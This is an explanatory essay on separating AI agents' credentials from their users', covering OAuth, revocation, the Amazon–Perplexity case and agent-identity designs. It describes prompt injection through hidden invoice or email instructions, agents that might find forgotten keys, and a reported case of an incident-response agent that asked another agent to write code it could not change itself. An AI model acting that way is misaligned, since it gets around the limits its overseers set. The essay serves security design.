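# Separating an AI agent's identity from its user's, so that either can be cut off alone

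## Accounts, access tokens and the trouble with shared passwords

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out in other systems. It may answer mail, edit code or prepare payments. The systems it uses require a credential before they accept a request, so an agent always works under its user's identity, its own identity, or a credential that names both. The choice matters most when someone has to take the agent's access away.

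Suppose an agent starts drafting the same payment over and over at two in the morning. The on-call engineer wants to stop it but still let its user sign in at eight as usual. If the agent has its own credential, the engineer can cancel that credential and leave everything else alone. If it uses the user's password, changing the password also locks out the user and any other program that relies on it. The engineer's options depend on how someone connected the agent months earlier, possibly without thinking of it as a decision about identity.

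### Accounts and tokens

Authentication means establishing who is making a request, and authorization means deciding what the requester may do. An employee who types a password and confirms a code on her phone has authenticated herself, but she may still not be authorized to open the payroll folder. Authenticating an agent involves two checks. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, which develops login standards, distinguishes checking that the software is the program it claims to be from checking that a real user meant to give it its permissions.

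Organisations create, check and disable accounts in a system called an identity provider. It lets an employee sign in once in the morning and then open mail, calendar and expenses without another password. A program that copies a company's files to a backup site each night has to sign in without a person present, so it usually uses a service account, which belongs to a program rather than a person.

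After sign-in, software usually sends an access token with each request instead of a password. The token is a string of characters that stands for a particular permission and usually expires soon. Much of the vocabulary comes from OAuth 2.0, an internet standard for giving one program limited access to a person's account on another. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) divides the work between two servers. The authorization server issues, renews and revokes tokens. The resource server checks the token before giving access to the data it holds or performing an action. When a travel app reads someone's calendar, the calendar service is the resource server, and the authorization server provides the page where the person approved the app. One company may run both, even as a single server.

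Each token has a scope, the list of things it permits. The travel app's token might permit reading the calendar but not deleting events. Whoever runs the authorization server decides which scopes exist, so a program can end up with a scope much wider than its job requires. Auth0's *Why AI Agents Need Their Own Permission Model* (2026), a guide from a company that sells identity software, describes a support agent whose job is to issue small goodwill refunds. The only billing scope available lets it refund any amount and cancel any subscription.

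Access tokens expire quickly; the one in Hardt's sample response lasts an hour. To keep working after that, a program may also hold a refresh token, a longer-lived credential used only to obtain new access tokens. The travel app can keep reading the calendar for months without the person signing in again, because it uses its refresh token to get a new access token whenever the old one expires. The app sends the refresh token only to the authorization server, never to the calendar service.

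Many access tokens are bearer tokens, which *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework: Bearer Token Usage* (Jones and Hardt, 2012) defines as tokens that any holder can use in the same way as any other holder, without proving possession of a cryptographic key. A cinema ticket works the same way, since the usher does not ask for a name. A valid bearer token therefore shows a resource server that somebody approved the access, but it is weaker evidence of who is using the token now. Newer additions to OAuth can tie a token to a key that the rightful program holds, which makes a stolen copy much harder to use.

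Finally, an app grant is a user's recorded permission for one named application to hold scoped tokens for the user's account. Many online services list these grants on a page of connected apps, with a button to remove each one.

### When programs asked for passwords

Before OAuth, a program that wanted someone's data from another service typically asked for that person's password and logged in with it. Hardt uses the example of a printing service that needs a customer's pictures from a photo-sharing site. Without OAuth, the customer would have typed their photo-site password into the printing service, and the photo site would have had little way to tell the printing service from the customer.

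The introduction to the standard lists five drawbacks. The outside program had to store the password for later use, typically in readable text. Servers had to keep supporting passwords despite their known weaknesses. The program got far more access than it needed, and the owner couldn't limit how long the access lasted or which data it covered. A break-in at any one program exposed the password and all the data it protected.

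The remaining drawback, and the one that matters to the engineer at two in the morning, is that an owner could cut off one program only by changing the password, which cut off all the others too. Suppose the customer has given the same password to the printing service, a backup tool and a program that makes slideshows, and then stops trusting the printing service. Changing the password shuts it out, but also stops the backups, perhaps without anyone noticing, and breaks the slideshows. To fix both, the customer has to type the new password into each program, which means other people hold it again. A customer who foresees this has a reason to leave the printing service connected.

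In OAuth 2.0, Hardt kept a procedure in which a program takes the user's password once and exchanges it for a token, but reserved it for highly trusted software, such as part of a device's operating system, and for cases where no other procedure is available. The program does not need to keep the password afterwards.

The old habit of sharing credentials has returned with agents. In *Back to the Future*, a post from NIST, the US standards agency, Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo report that people giving agents their personal and workplace credentials "has quickly become a common pattern". They also describe a similar pattern, in which someone installs an agent on a laptop and runs it under their own local account. The agent can then pass for the user and reach most of what the user can reach. In both cases, the agent uses a human credential, meaning a password, login session, key or personal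 token that makes its holder appear to be the person.

The post's evidence that organisations do this comes from conversations with the industry and public comments on a proposed project. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed the project, partly to let access systems distinguish agents from people. The evidence is enough to show that the practice exists and worries specialists, but the post gives no count of how many organisations do it.

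### How OAuth gives each program its own access

OAuth solved this by giving the printing service a different credential from the customer's. First, the developer registers the printing service with the authorization server and receives a client identifier, which is a public name for the program ("client" is the standard's word for the program that asks for access). The usual procedure then runs as follows.

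1. The printing service sends the customer's browser to the authorization server, together with its client identifier, the scopes it wants and an address to return to.
2. The customer signs in on the authorization server's own page and agrees or refuses. The printing service never sees the password.
3. If the customer agrees, the authorization server sends the browser back with an authorization code, a string that works once and should expire within ten minutes.
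4. The printing service passes the code directly to the authorization server and, if it is able to keep a secret, proves which program it is.
5. The authorization server checks the code, the program and the return address. It replies with an access token and sometimes a refresh token.

If the authorization server grants a narrower scope than the printing service requested, it has to tell the service. The printing service then sends its access token to the photo site with each request. Jones and Hardt define separate errors for different failures. One covers expired or revoked tokens, and the program may then try to get a new token and repeat the request. Another means that the token is valid but does not cover the action, so the program needs wider permission.

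The customer can now cut off the printing service alone, whereas before, cutting off one program meant cutting off all of them. Once the customer removes the service's app grant, the authorization server stops issuing it tokens based on that consent. The password stays the same, and the backup tool keeps using its own tokens. This is called revocation, which means ending the validity of a token, grant or account before it would expire. Forms of revocation differ in what they remove, and an access token that has already been issued may keep working after its grant is removed.

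The separation is only as reliable as the authorization server's ability to identify the program it is dealing with. A program on a company's own server can keep a secret safe and use it to prove its identity, but a program on the user's laptop, where many agents run, generally cannot, because anyone with the laptop could extract the secret. Hardt forbids authorization servers to rely on such a program's credentials to identify it. South adds that a client identifier is often the only identity an agent has, and that it provides little information about what the agent is.

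OAuth also covers programs that act on their own behalf. The program presents its own credential to the authorization server, with no customer or consent page involved, and receives a token for resources that it controls or that someone has arranged in advance for it to use. The nightly backup program could work this way.

### What is different about an agent

In OAuth's terms, an agent is another client, and South treats it that way. The paper finds existing OAuth adequate for an agent that works inside one organisation while its user is present. Difficulties arise when the agent works across organisations or while its user is absent. Auth0's explanation is that older access systems assume a requester is either a person in a session of limited length or a background service that follows fixed code, and an agent fits neither description. Auth0 sells a product in this area, but its account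 is fair, and government guidance on agents describes much the same features.

A conventional payroll program follows the path its programmers wrote. An agent picks its own steps, and may pick different ones when given the same instruction twice, according to *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and five other national cyber agencies. South imagines an analyst who tells an advertising agent to move the budget to get more clicks, which could lead to hundreds of separate changes to campaigns and bids within seconds. Whoever approved the agent's access approved a range of actions, most of which nobody had yet thought of. The instruction can also be vague. Clicking a button labelled "pay" clearly records what the user wanted, but when a user forwards an email thread and asks the agent to sort it out, the agent has to infer how much authority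 it has.

Outsiders can also influence which steps the agent takes. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in material that the agent will read, such as an email, and the agent follows them as though they came from its user. An agent that has always worked properly can therefore go wrong after reading a single message, with no change to its code or permissions.

Agents also keep working after their users log off. South gives the example of an agent that onboards a new employee for a manager, ordering equipment and setting up accounts and benefits over days or weeks. Short-lived tokens tied to the manager's login session would expire long before the agent finished. It needs a longer-lasting credential, and with one, it keeps its access after the manager's session ends.

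Some agents start other agents and hand them parts of the job. The resource server may then receive a request from a program the user has never heard of, several steps removed from the original consent. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that operators cannot always see these chains of agents. Stopping the first agent does not necessarily stop the ones it started.

One agent may also serve several people at once. OAuth lets a program use some of one person's permissions, so it is poorly suited to an agent that answers questions in a shared chat channel. In South's example, an agent connected by a chief financial officer can read salaries and may repeat them to colleagues in the channel who have no right to see them. South found no widely used protocol for agents that a group shares.

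Many agents reach other systems through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic's *What is Model Context Protocol?* describes as an open standard for how language models communicate with external systems. Booth and colleagues note that MCP's main authorization method is OAuth. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports that MCP's software development kits had passed 400 million downloads a month.

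### Amira and her invoice agent

The rest of this discussion uses an invented example. Amira is an accounts-payable analyst, who handles the bills her company owes its suppliers. Her account lets her read invoices, draft payments, approve payments and read payroll. She uses an agent that compares each invoice with the corresponding purchase order, the company's record of what it agreed to buy, and drafts a payment if they match. A person then approves or rejects the payment. The agent runs when Amira asks it to, and also every night after she has logged off, to process any new invoices.

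| Permission | Amira has it | The agent needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Read invoices | Yes | Yes |
| Draft payments | Yes | Yes |
| Approve payments | Yes | No |
| Read payroll | Yes | No |
| Read purchase orders | No | Yes |

The permissions Amira has and the permissions the agent needs overlap but are not the same. Amira can approve payments and read payroll, which the agent does not need to do. The agent needs to read purchase orders, which her account does not allow.

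In a scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate, a company gives a procurement agent broad access to its finance systems, email and contracts, and reviews the permissions only once, when it deploys the agent. An attacker takes over a minor tool connected to the agent and can then change contracts and approve payments. The attacker's actions appear in the logs as those of a trusted agent, which delays discovery.

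Amira's agent could have any of three identities. First, it could use Amira's own access, through either a human credential or tokens for her account under an app grant. With a human credential, the agent appears in the payment system only as Amira, which is called impersonation. Second, it could have an agent identity, which is its own account or identifier, with permissions that an administrator chooses and can withdraw without affecting Amira's. Third, it could carry a delegated token, which names Amira as the person whose authority is in use and the agent as the one using it.

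## The case for letting an agent use its user's access

If the invoice agent uses Amira's access, her company can have it running this afternoon. Her account already exists, her manager has decided what she may do with it, and the payment system enforces those limits. Nobody has to create an account for the agent, work out its permissions or remember to close the account when the company stops using the agent. If Amira moves to another department, an administrator updates her permissions once, and the change applies to the agent too.

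Those limits are much of the reason to let an agent use its user's access. The payment system checks each request against Amira's permissions, whether she or the agent wrote it, so an agent using her access cannot open a record that she could not open herself. A separate account lacks this guarantee, because an administrator may give it too much access, and Amira could then use the agent to read records she is not allowed to see. The guarantee does depend on the agent serving only her. The finance chief's agent, which might repeat salaries in a shared channel, would also be using its user's access.

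The rest of the argument concerns responsibility. Jason Clinton, deputy chief information security officer at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, makes it in *Zero risk isn't the job* (Clinton, 2026). He places everything Anthropic deploys at one of two ends of a spectrum. At one end is the service account, which is limited to a single job. At the other is what he calls the human credential. An employee who uses a chat window, or a personal agent such as Anthropic's Claude Cowork, answers for the outcome, as for anything else done with their credentials. Clinton distrusts the middle of the spectrum, where an agent acts on authority delegated by someone who does not monitor what it does.

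The rule is attractive because workplaces already follow it. If the agent drafts a payment to the wrong supplier, Amira's manager asks Amira about it. She knows the invoices better than any administrator, and she has a reason to check the agent's work and to stop using the agent if it keeps making mistakes. Clinton has a product to promote, but the guide describes how Anthropic runs its own agents and openly discusses some of the weak points.

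### What the other system sees

People give an agent their access in several ways. In the ones below, the agent impersonates its user, though not necessarily with intent to deceive. Amira may have set this up herself to save time.

The crudest way is for Amira to paste her password into the agent. The payment system then records the agent's sign-in and activity as hers. The sign-in may come from an unfamiliar network address, but so do hers when she travels. She could instead paste in a personal token, a long-lived key that some services let users create for their own scripts. The service can usually detect that a program is calling, but not which one, and it still treats the caller as Amira. NIST warns that people often leave such keys unprotected in configuration files and logs. If a thief copies the key, an entry under Amira's name in the payment system's log could come from her, her agent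 or the thief.

Amira could also run the agent on her laptop under her own operating-system account, where it can use the credentials stored by her other programs. The laptop attributes the agent's commands to her. A remote service receives the agent's requests from her usual machine with her usual credentials, so even the network address doesn't distinguish them from her own.

A browser agent works in a browser where the user has already signed in. A website typically recognises a signed-in browser by a session cookie, a piece of data that the browser sends with each request. The browser sends the same cookie whether the user or the agent clicks. The assistant in Comet, a browser from the AI company Perplexity, works this way. In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026), a US appeals court ruling, Judge Milan Smith describes what happens when a user asks the assistant to find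 something on Amazon. The assistant takes screenshots of the page, sends them from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on how to navigate the site. Only the browser on the user's computer communicates with Amazon.

Browsers also send a user-agent string, a line of text that identifies the software. Comet could use it to tell a website that an agent is active, but the site can't verify the line because the browser's maker decides what it contains. Amazon alleges that Comet disguised itself as Google Chrome, according to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*.

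### How Claude Cowork connects to a user's accounts

Clinton puts Cowork at the human-credential end, but Cowork does not need Amira's password to reach her mail. It uses connectors, links to other systems such as mail or document storage. An administrator first enables a connector for the organisation, and each user then authorises their own account. The second step resembles the consent page where the customer approved the printing service. The agent can receive a scoped token for Amira's account, and she could withdraw that token without changing her password.

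A company therefore has to decide separately who answers for the agent and which credential it carries. It can hold Amira responsible for everything the agent does and still give the agent a token that permits much less than her password would. Much of the case for letting the agent use her own credentials still applies, because the agent works within her permissions, nobody creates another account, and she answers for the result.

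Administrators can narrow the agent's reach further by removing individual actions from a connector, so that the agent can draft documents but not send them, or search but not delete. Clinton advises anyone worried about a deleted production database to take the delete action off the agent's list of tools, because the agent cannot attempt an action that is not there. This limits the agent's use of the connector but does not necessarily narrow the underlying token, so another program that obtained the token might still be able to delete.

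Cowork can also send a record of every action to the company's security monitoring system, including the tool, its parameters, whether it succeeded and which user the agent was working for. Administrators can turn off connectors for the whole organisation with a single switch, even in sessions already in progress, or withdraw access from particular groups. The engineer at two in the morning could use these controls to stop the agents without locking anyone out of their accounts, which would not be possible if the agents were using pasted passwords.

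### Responsible for what?

NIST's first objection is that shared credentials destroy the accountability Clinton's rule is supposed to secure. Fisher and Galluzzo, who wrote the post, are concerned with evidence. An organisation may need to prove that a particular person did something, especially in payments and health records, so that the person cannot plausibly deny it later. Security specialists call this non-repudiation.

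Suppose Amira's account approves a payment to a fraudulent supplier. She says her agent did it after reading an invoice with hidden instructions. The payment system's log would list Amira as the approver whether she or the agent approved the payment. If the company holds her responsible, it may be punishing her for something she neither did nor knew about. If it accepts her explanation, any employee who commits fraud can blame an agent.

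Clinton's rule establishes who is responsible for the payment, but not whether the user or the agent made it. Clinton plainly cares about both. One of the four questions that Anthropic's security team asks about a proposed agent is whether anyone can tell its actions from the user's. (The others concern the untrusted material it reads, what it can do and on whose behalf, and how much damage it could cause.) Cowork's activity record mostly makes this possible, although as of July 2026 Cowork's activity did not appear in Anthropic's formal audit logs. But the record belongs to the company that runs the agent, and a supplier or bank on the other end sees only its own log. If an employee pastes a password into an unapproved tool, the company probably has no record of the agent's actions either.

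The missing evidence also slows the response. In Clinton's view, an agent that has drifted away from what its user wants is indistinguishable from an insider attack. Clinton cites a 2026 report by the Ponemon Institute, a research group, which found that organisations took an average of 67 days to contain an insider incident. If the agent shares Amira's credential, investigators also have to work out whether the cause is a dishonest employee or a faulty program.

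The rule works best when someone is at the keyboard. When Amira starts the agent after lunch and reviews its drafts, she can reasonably answer for them. At two in the morning she is asleep, and though she may still be responsible on paper, she can't notice the repeated payments or stop them. Clinton's own examples of agents that run without a person in charge of each session, such as one that responds to security incidents and another that sorts support tickets, use service accounts. So even by Clinton's reasoning, the human-credential model suits Amira's daytime runs much better than the nightly ones.

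### How much her access covers

The second objection is that a user's access is usually far too broad for the agent's job. The agent can do only what Amira can do in the payment system, but that includes approving payments and reading payroll, which the agent should not do.

An agent may cause trouble with permissions that Amira has held safely for years, partly because people leave most of their permissions unused most of the time, and an agent that picks its own steps may not. NIST warns that agents may use unexpected tools or data and could delete whole datasets. They could also find forgotten credentials and use them to gain more access, so running an agent under its user's account doesn't guarantee that it stays within that account's permissions. If an old administrator's key is in a folder on Amira's laptop, the agent may find it and reach systems that her own account can't open.

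Harm can also come from actions that are each within Amira's permissions. Clinton writes that for many organisations the most likely threat from agents is a data leak, made possible when people connect separate systems through personal agents with too little oversight. Amira may read payroll and write to suppliers, and nothing in her permissions stops an agent using her access from putting a payroll figure into an email to a supplier.

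Defenders can reply that a sandbox contains most of this. A sandbox is a closed environment where a program can run without touching the rest of the machine, and NIST itself recommends one for local agents. In Cowork's remote sessions, the agent runs in a temporary sandbox on Anthropic's infrastructure and can contact only approved destinations. A proxy outside the sandbox adds the connector tokens. That agent would never find the old key on Amira's laptop, and an attacker who misled it would have trouble sending stolen data out.

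The sandbox works well against stray files and stolen data. It does much less to protect the payment system, which has to be an approved destination for the agent to work at all. Once the agent can reach that system with Amira's full access, the sandbox does not stop it from approving a payment. Some of the most useful features also need access outside the sandbox. Cowork still relies on a desktop app, which reaches the user's machine directly, to open local files and to operate the browser or the computer.

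A second reply is that the agent can ask the user before each risky action. This gives Amira a chance to catch the bad payment, and her answer is some evidence of what she wanted. NIST worries that an agent that asks too often trains people to click "allow" without reading. Attackers already exploit this habit at sign-in by sending login prompts to a person's phone until the person approves one. An agent could also use requests for input to ask for the user's password.

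Removing actions in advance avoids the constant questions and is the better control wherever it is available. But it requires a fixed list of actions, such as a connector's, and an agent that can click anything in a browser or type any command has no such list. Clinton rates Claude for Chrome and Claude Code, Anthropic's browser and programming agents, as riskier because an agent barred from deleting a production resource in one way could still delete it through an engineer's browser or command-line tool.

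The remaining reply is convenience, and it may be the hardest to dismiss. According to Clinton, when security teams refuse requests for agents, employees connect them anyway, and the security team then has no record of what the agents do and usually no way to switch them off. NIST largely agrees about consumers, who it says will keep sharing their credentials unless the secure way is also the easy way.

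I read this as a reason to offer employees something as easy as pasting a password, not as a defence of pasting one. Authorising a connector takes an employee little more effort, and it lets the company cut off the agent without cutting off the employee. Where a service doesn't offer or allow a connector, the user's own session may be the agent's only way in.

### Amazon wants the customer without the agent

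An employer can decide which agents its staff use and require each one to identify itself, but an online shop has little or no control over the agents its customers use. NIST expects such services to struggle to tell agents from people, especially when customers share their credentials. The standards body FIDO is working on ways to give agents credentials tied to a user's identity, but that work is at an early stage.

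Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive that the company's AI products could not use Amazon's store, and it repeated this after the launch. In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and a similar Californian law. The complaint accused Perplexity of computer fraud for failing to disclose when Comet was shopping on a real person's behalf, as Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Sues to Stop Perplexity From Using AI Tool to Buy Stuff* (2025) reported.

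Amazon had a helpful precedent. In 2016 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, held that a platform could shut out a third party even when users had voluntarily given that party their credentials. *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Jones Day, notes that no court had applied this reasoning to AI agents before the Amazon case. In March 2026 the trial judge found strong evidence that Perplexity was entering accounts with the customer's permission but without Amazon's, and issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary order made before trial. The appeals court put the order on hold while it considered the case.

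At the June hearing, Eric Tung, one of the appeal judges, suggested that perhaps "the user is giving the key to Perplexity", which then enters Amazon's computers. Tung added that much of the case depended on finding the right analogy, according to a news report carried by Stockopedia.

The court chose a different analogy when it cancelled the injunction on August 4, 2026, and Smith's reasoning comes close to the argument for letting agents use their users' access. Smith reasoned that the hacking law punishes a person or company that enters a computer without authorization, and that the assistant is a tool rather than a person. Perplexity received screenshots and sent instructions, but in Smith's view that alone did not amount to entering Amazon's servers. The user accessed Amazon, with the assistant's help. Smith added that Amazon's reading of the law could expose ordinary customers to prosecution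 for helping Perplexity.

Smith kept the ruling narrow. It covers only the meaning of "access" in these two laws, on the facts before the court, and leaves open whether Perplexity could be liable in other ways. It also depends on how Comet works. An agent that stored the customer's password and signed in from its maker's servers would be more like the service in the 2016 case, and might well fare worse in court.

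Amazon asked for a rehearing. It argued that website owners are entitled to guard against rogue agents and are best placed to do so, according to MLex (2026), a legal news service. On September 10 the court left its ruling in place, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported.

Ten days later, Amazon began blocking another agent, Meta's new assistant Muse. *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026) reports that Amazon had first asked Meta to remove the store from Muse. According to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026), Amazon says that Muse does not identify itself while browsing and appears to capture and store customers' credentials. Meta had said at launch that passwords go into secure storage, which lets Muse use them without seeing them.

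The block suggests that a site can sometimes recognise an agent that does not identify itself. Amazon also identified and blocked Comet at first, and the two companies dispute whether Perplexity then knowingly altered its user-agent string. But detection takes continual work. The trial judge noted that Amazon's employees had spent many hours building tools to find Comet and keep it out, when an accurate label would have let Amazon block it directly.

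A serious argument against requiring that label is that a shop able to recognise every agent can also turn away its competitors' agents. Amazon launched its own agents in 2025, and Perplexity called the lawsuit an attempt to suppress a rival product. An agent that looks like its user leaves the choice of tool with the customer, and Smith thought the injunction would have impaired consumer choice. According to Constantin, Amazon replies that a food delivery app has to respect a restaurant's decision not to take part, and that shopping agents should do the same. Whichever side is right about shops, consumer choice is a weak argument for letting Amira's agent look like her at work, because her employer decides which tools she may use there and needs to be able to tell her apart from them.

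On September 21, Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. Constantin says that both the complaint and the Muse block rely on contract law instead of hacking law, a route that Smith had expressly left open. Muse users who tried to shop on Amazon saw a notice that an unauthorised agent's continued access violates the conditions Amazon's customers have agreed to. Those conditions bind the customer, so if Amazon enforced them by closing accounts, it would lose the customers it is trying to keep.

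## The case for giving an agent its own account

If the invoice agent has its own account, an administrator can give it only the permissions its job requires. The administrator can grant access to purchase orders but not to payment approvals or payroll, and can later disable the account without affecting Amira's.

Supporters of separate accounts add that when an agent works long after the request, or several people direct it at once, choosing one person's credentials for it is somewhat arbitrary. If three members of the finance team give the invoice agent instructions in a shared channel, Amira's access may be too broad for the other two, while the newest trainee's might not be enough to open the invoice.

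Staff changes cause trouble too. If the team depends on an agent that uses Amira's access, the invoice checks may stop the day she moves to another department, and her colleagues may take a while to work out why.

### How Claude Tag uses its own accounts

Claude Tag is an agent that colleagues call into a Slack channel by tagging it, as they would a person. Anthropic's *Agent identity in Claude Tag* explains why the company doesn't run it on its users' accounts. One reason is that the length of task an agent can reliably finish alone has been doubling roughly every four months, and agents now schedule some of their own work for later. Another is that if three engineers and a product manager were debugging together in a channel, no one person's permissions would be right all the time.

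Claude has a separate account in each system it uses. It posts in Slack as the Claude app, submits code changes through its own GitHub app, and queries the company's data warehouse under a service account that an administrator sets up. In a Slack channel, Claude doesn't use any employee's credentials, so members can't use it to get into a colleague's private documents.

An administrator decides what Claude can reach in each channel. Every channel inherits a workspace identity, which is a basic set of connections and skills. The administrator can change this set for particular channels, for example by giving the engineering channel access to GitHub or limiting the customer database to one private channel. Two channels can also use different keys for the same service, so that Claude has read-only access to the data warehouse from a general channel but can also write to it from the data team's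 private channel.

Claude has one identity across a workspace's public channels and a separate identity in each private channel. In the legal team's private channel, Claude can't reach code unless an administrator has granted it access there, and what it learns in that channel stays out of the wider workspace. The obvious objection to this design is that permissions depend on the channel rather than the person asking, so a member who can't open a code repository may be able to have Claude read it.

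When Amira messages Claude privately, however, it runs on her own Claude account, with her connectors and credentials, and the result appears under her name. Anthropic recommends direct messages for email drafts and for software that only one person has a licence to use. The same request from Amira can therefore run under her account or the agent's own, depending on where she types it.

Anthropic claims that revoking an identity ends Claude's access everywhere that identity was in use, and takes much less effort than checking an agent's actions across dozens of user accounts. The saving is plausible because an administrator has only one identity to find. But the effect depends on which identity is revoked. Revoking the finance team's private identity leaves Claude working elsewhere, while revoking the workspace identity affects all the public channels that share it. To stop Claude in just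 one public channel, the administrator would have to disable Claude Tag there. Direct messages don't depend on the channel identities, so an employee could presumably continue the same task in private.

Separate accounts also improve the records. Claude Tag logs every network call that Claude makes with its own credentials, and each connected system records the action under Claude's account. In the disputed payment to a fraudulent supplier, the payment system's log would show whether the payment came from Claude's account or Amira's, though it might not identify the person who asked Claude to act.

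Anthropic gives conflicting advice on how much access to grant an agent. It reports that the teams that benefit most grant generous access from the start and cut back later, because each connected system makes the others more useful. But it also recommends starting with basic access in a few channels, reading the logs and adding one grant at a time. The cautious approach suits a finance team better. A separate account lets an administrator give an agent narrow permissions, but the administrator still has to choose them.

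### An agent that asked another agent for help

Anthropic's incident-response agent shows how a narrow account holds up when the model using it improves. According to Clinton, the company built it to take over an engineer's routine work at the start of a security incident: opening a channel, bringing in the right people and keeping notes. With its three tools, it could read production logs (which contained no personal data), use Slack to open the incident channel and run the process, and draft a Google Doc for the review afterwards.

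The agent could write new documents and Slack messages, but it couldn't edit or delete anything, change permissions or contact outside addresses. The worst outcome the security team could think of was mildly sensitive log lines appearing in an already restricted incident channel. A record of every action also went to the company's security monitoring system, where anything unexpected would show up within minutes.

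In November 2025 Anthropic moved the agent from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Opus 4.5 and left its tools, permissions and prompts unchanged. During an incident soon afterwards, the agent found the root cause in a stack trace, a record of what a program was doing when it failed. The human responder had not arrived, and the agent had no access to the code, so it messaged another agent on Slack that did and asked it to write a fix. A person reviewed the other agent's code change before it went into production. Anthropic's staff later reconstructed these events from the logs, including the model's written reasoning.

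Clinton concludes that a company should limit what an agent can reach and do, whatever it believes the current model is capable of. Suppose Anthropic had given the agent permission to change production code because it assumed Opus 4 would never manage to use it. The new model could have started using that permission on its first day, without anyone approving the change. Clinton also worries about companies relying on elaborate prompts and supporting software for control. Better models make these unnecessary, so developers remove them, and the company loses that control.

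The permissions kept the agent from changing code itself, but it still got a code change made, because permission to write in Slack let it ask other agents for things. The result was harmless because a human had to review the other agent's work. Clinton estimated that the worst possible outcome was a submitted code change containing a line from the production log. If the other agent had been able to put its own code into production, the worst case would have been much worse. Disabling the first agent's account would not have withdrawn a request it had already sent.

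The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, lists this kind of combination as a threat in *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026). Two agents that pass requests to each other can do together what neither could do alone. An administrator who sets up the invoice agent therefore has to consider which agents it can message as well as which systems it can open. If it can message an agent that approves payments, denying it permission to approve them itself gives less protection than it appears to.

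Anthropic now routinely uses such exchanges between agents, with people watching. As of July 2026, an internal system much like Claude Tag wrote more than half of the code submitted for review at the company. The agent's own account is only part of the protection. Clinton considers this way of working safe mainly because it happens on temporary machines kept apart from production keys and accounts, and because a person reviews the code before it is merged.

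### What the government agencies recommend

On May 1, 2026, the US cyber security agency CISA (2026) announced guidance on agents, written with the Australian Signals Directorate and four other agencies. The agencies tell developers to build each agent as a "distinct principal", where a principal is anything to which a system can grant permissions. They also want each agent to have its own cryptographic keys or certificates.

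They also want organisations to keep a registry of trusted agents and compare it regularly with the agents that are actually running. Systems should refuse any agent or key that is missing from the registry. An employee could then still start an unapproved agent, but it would get nowhere with a system that follows the rule. (An agent with an employee's password would still get through.)

One of the agencies' reasons is that attackers can steal agents' keys when organisations leave them unchanged, share them among several agents or protect them badly. An attacker using a trusted agent's identity is hard to notice because detection tools look for unusual behaviour. The agencies therefore recommend that credentials expire when the job is finished and that agents give fresh cryptographic proof of their identity before each privileged request.

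In the agencies' own procurement scenario, the agent already acted under a trusted identity, and the attacker did the damage with the excessive permissions attached to it. A distinct identity would not have protected the company. *AGENTSEC03-BP02 Separate agent and human user permission*, a guidance page from Amazon Web Services, separates two requirements that organisations often confuse. The agent needs an identity distinct from any person's, and that identity should carry only the permissions the agent's tasks require.

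The agencies are more cautious than the companies selling agents. They advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad access. Read strictly, this advice might rule out the invoice agent, even though a person approves every payment it drafts.

### How much should one identity cover?

If each agent gets its own identity, someone still has to decide what counts as one agent. Suppose Amira's company runs four copies of the invoice agent, one for each regional office, and its lawyers use the same model to read contracts. These could count as one agent, two or five. The Coalition for Secure AI describes three possible units: a model, a function or a running instance. The table shows how each would apply on a night when only the northern office's copy is repeating payments.

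| One identity for each | The Coalition's example | What revoking the identity would stop |
|---|---|---|
| Model | One version of a fraud-detection model that several customers share | All four invoice agents and the lawyers' contract agent |
| Function | Billing reconciliation, separate from support automation | All four invoice agents |
| Instance | One agent that processes one customer's stream of data | The northern office's invoice agent |

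If the company set up all four copies to present the same identity, the payment system can't tell them apart and has to accept all of them or none. The company then can't revoke the faulty copy's access without revoking the others' too. The engineer might find the machine running the faulty copy and shut it down by hand, but that takes longer and doesn't stop someone using a stolen credential.

The Coalition recommends giving each running instance its own identity, derived from a record of the agent's code, configuration and policy. This creates more identities to track, and revoking a single instance isn't always enough. If a company's four invoice agents share faulty instructions, stopping one leaves three others likely to make the same mistake. The company would then want to stop all four at once, which it can do quickly only if it has recorded which instances belong together.

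Claude Tag ties its identities to places, which doesn't quite match any of the three units. Two unrelated jobs in the same private channel share an identity, so if one goes wrong, revoking that identity stops both.

A service account shared by many agents has the same problem as a shared password. Suppose the company creates one account called finance-automation and gives its credentials to the invoice agent, an expenses agent and an agent that registers new suppliers. Nobody's personal login is at risk, and Amira can keep working whatever happens to the account. But changing the credential to stop the invoice agent also stops the other two until someone sets them up again. The account also needs every permission that any of the three requires, so the expenses agent can draft supplier payments.

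AWS lists sharing one service account among several agents as a mistake, because it makes actions harder to trace to one agent and incidents harder to respond to. The Coalition gives an example similar to Amira's, in which hidden instructions lead an invoice agent with broad access to alter supplier records and start fraudulent payments, all under a shared technical account. The Coalition includes removing shared accounts in the first phase of its plan for organisations adopting agents.

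Oddly, it also describes a "crew" pattern in which collaborating agents share a service account, with specially protected keys and a label that identifies the group. The protection makes the keys harder to steal, but the label doesn't identify which agent went wrong. The organisation also can't cut off one agent without cutting off the rest, which is reasonable if they always start and stop together.

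### How three cloud platforms represent an agent

The large cloud platforms have each built a way to give agents their own identities, and they draw the unit differently.

Microsoft offers Entra Agent ID, part of its identity provider, for giving agents their own accounts. It advises against giving agents either ordinary user accounts or service principals, the accounts that Entra normally gives to software. Microsoft says service principals suit programs with fixed behaviour. It objects that they don't require a sponsor, their audit entries don't identify agents as agents, and there is no way to manage them as a group from creation to removal. Entra Agent ID's sponsor requirement partly addresses Clinton's concern about accountability, because an agent with its own account still has someone who answers for it.

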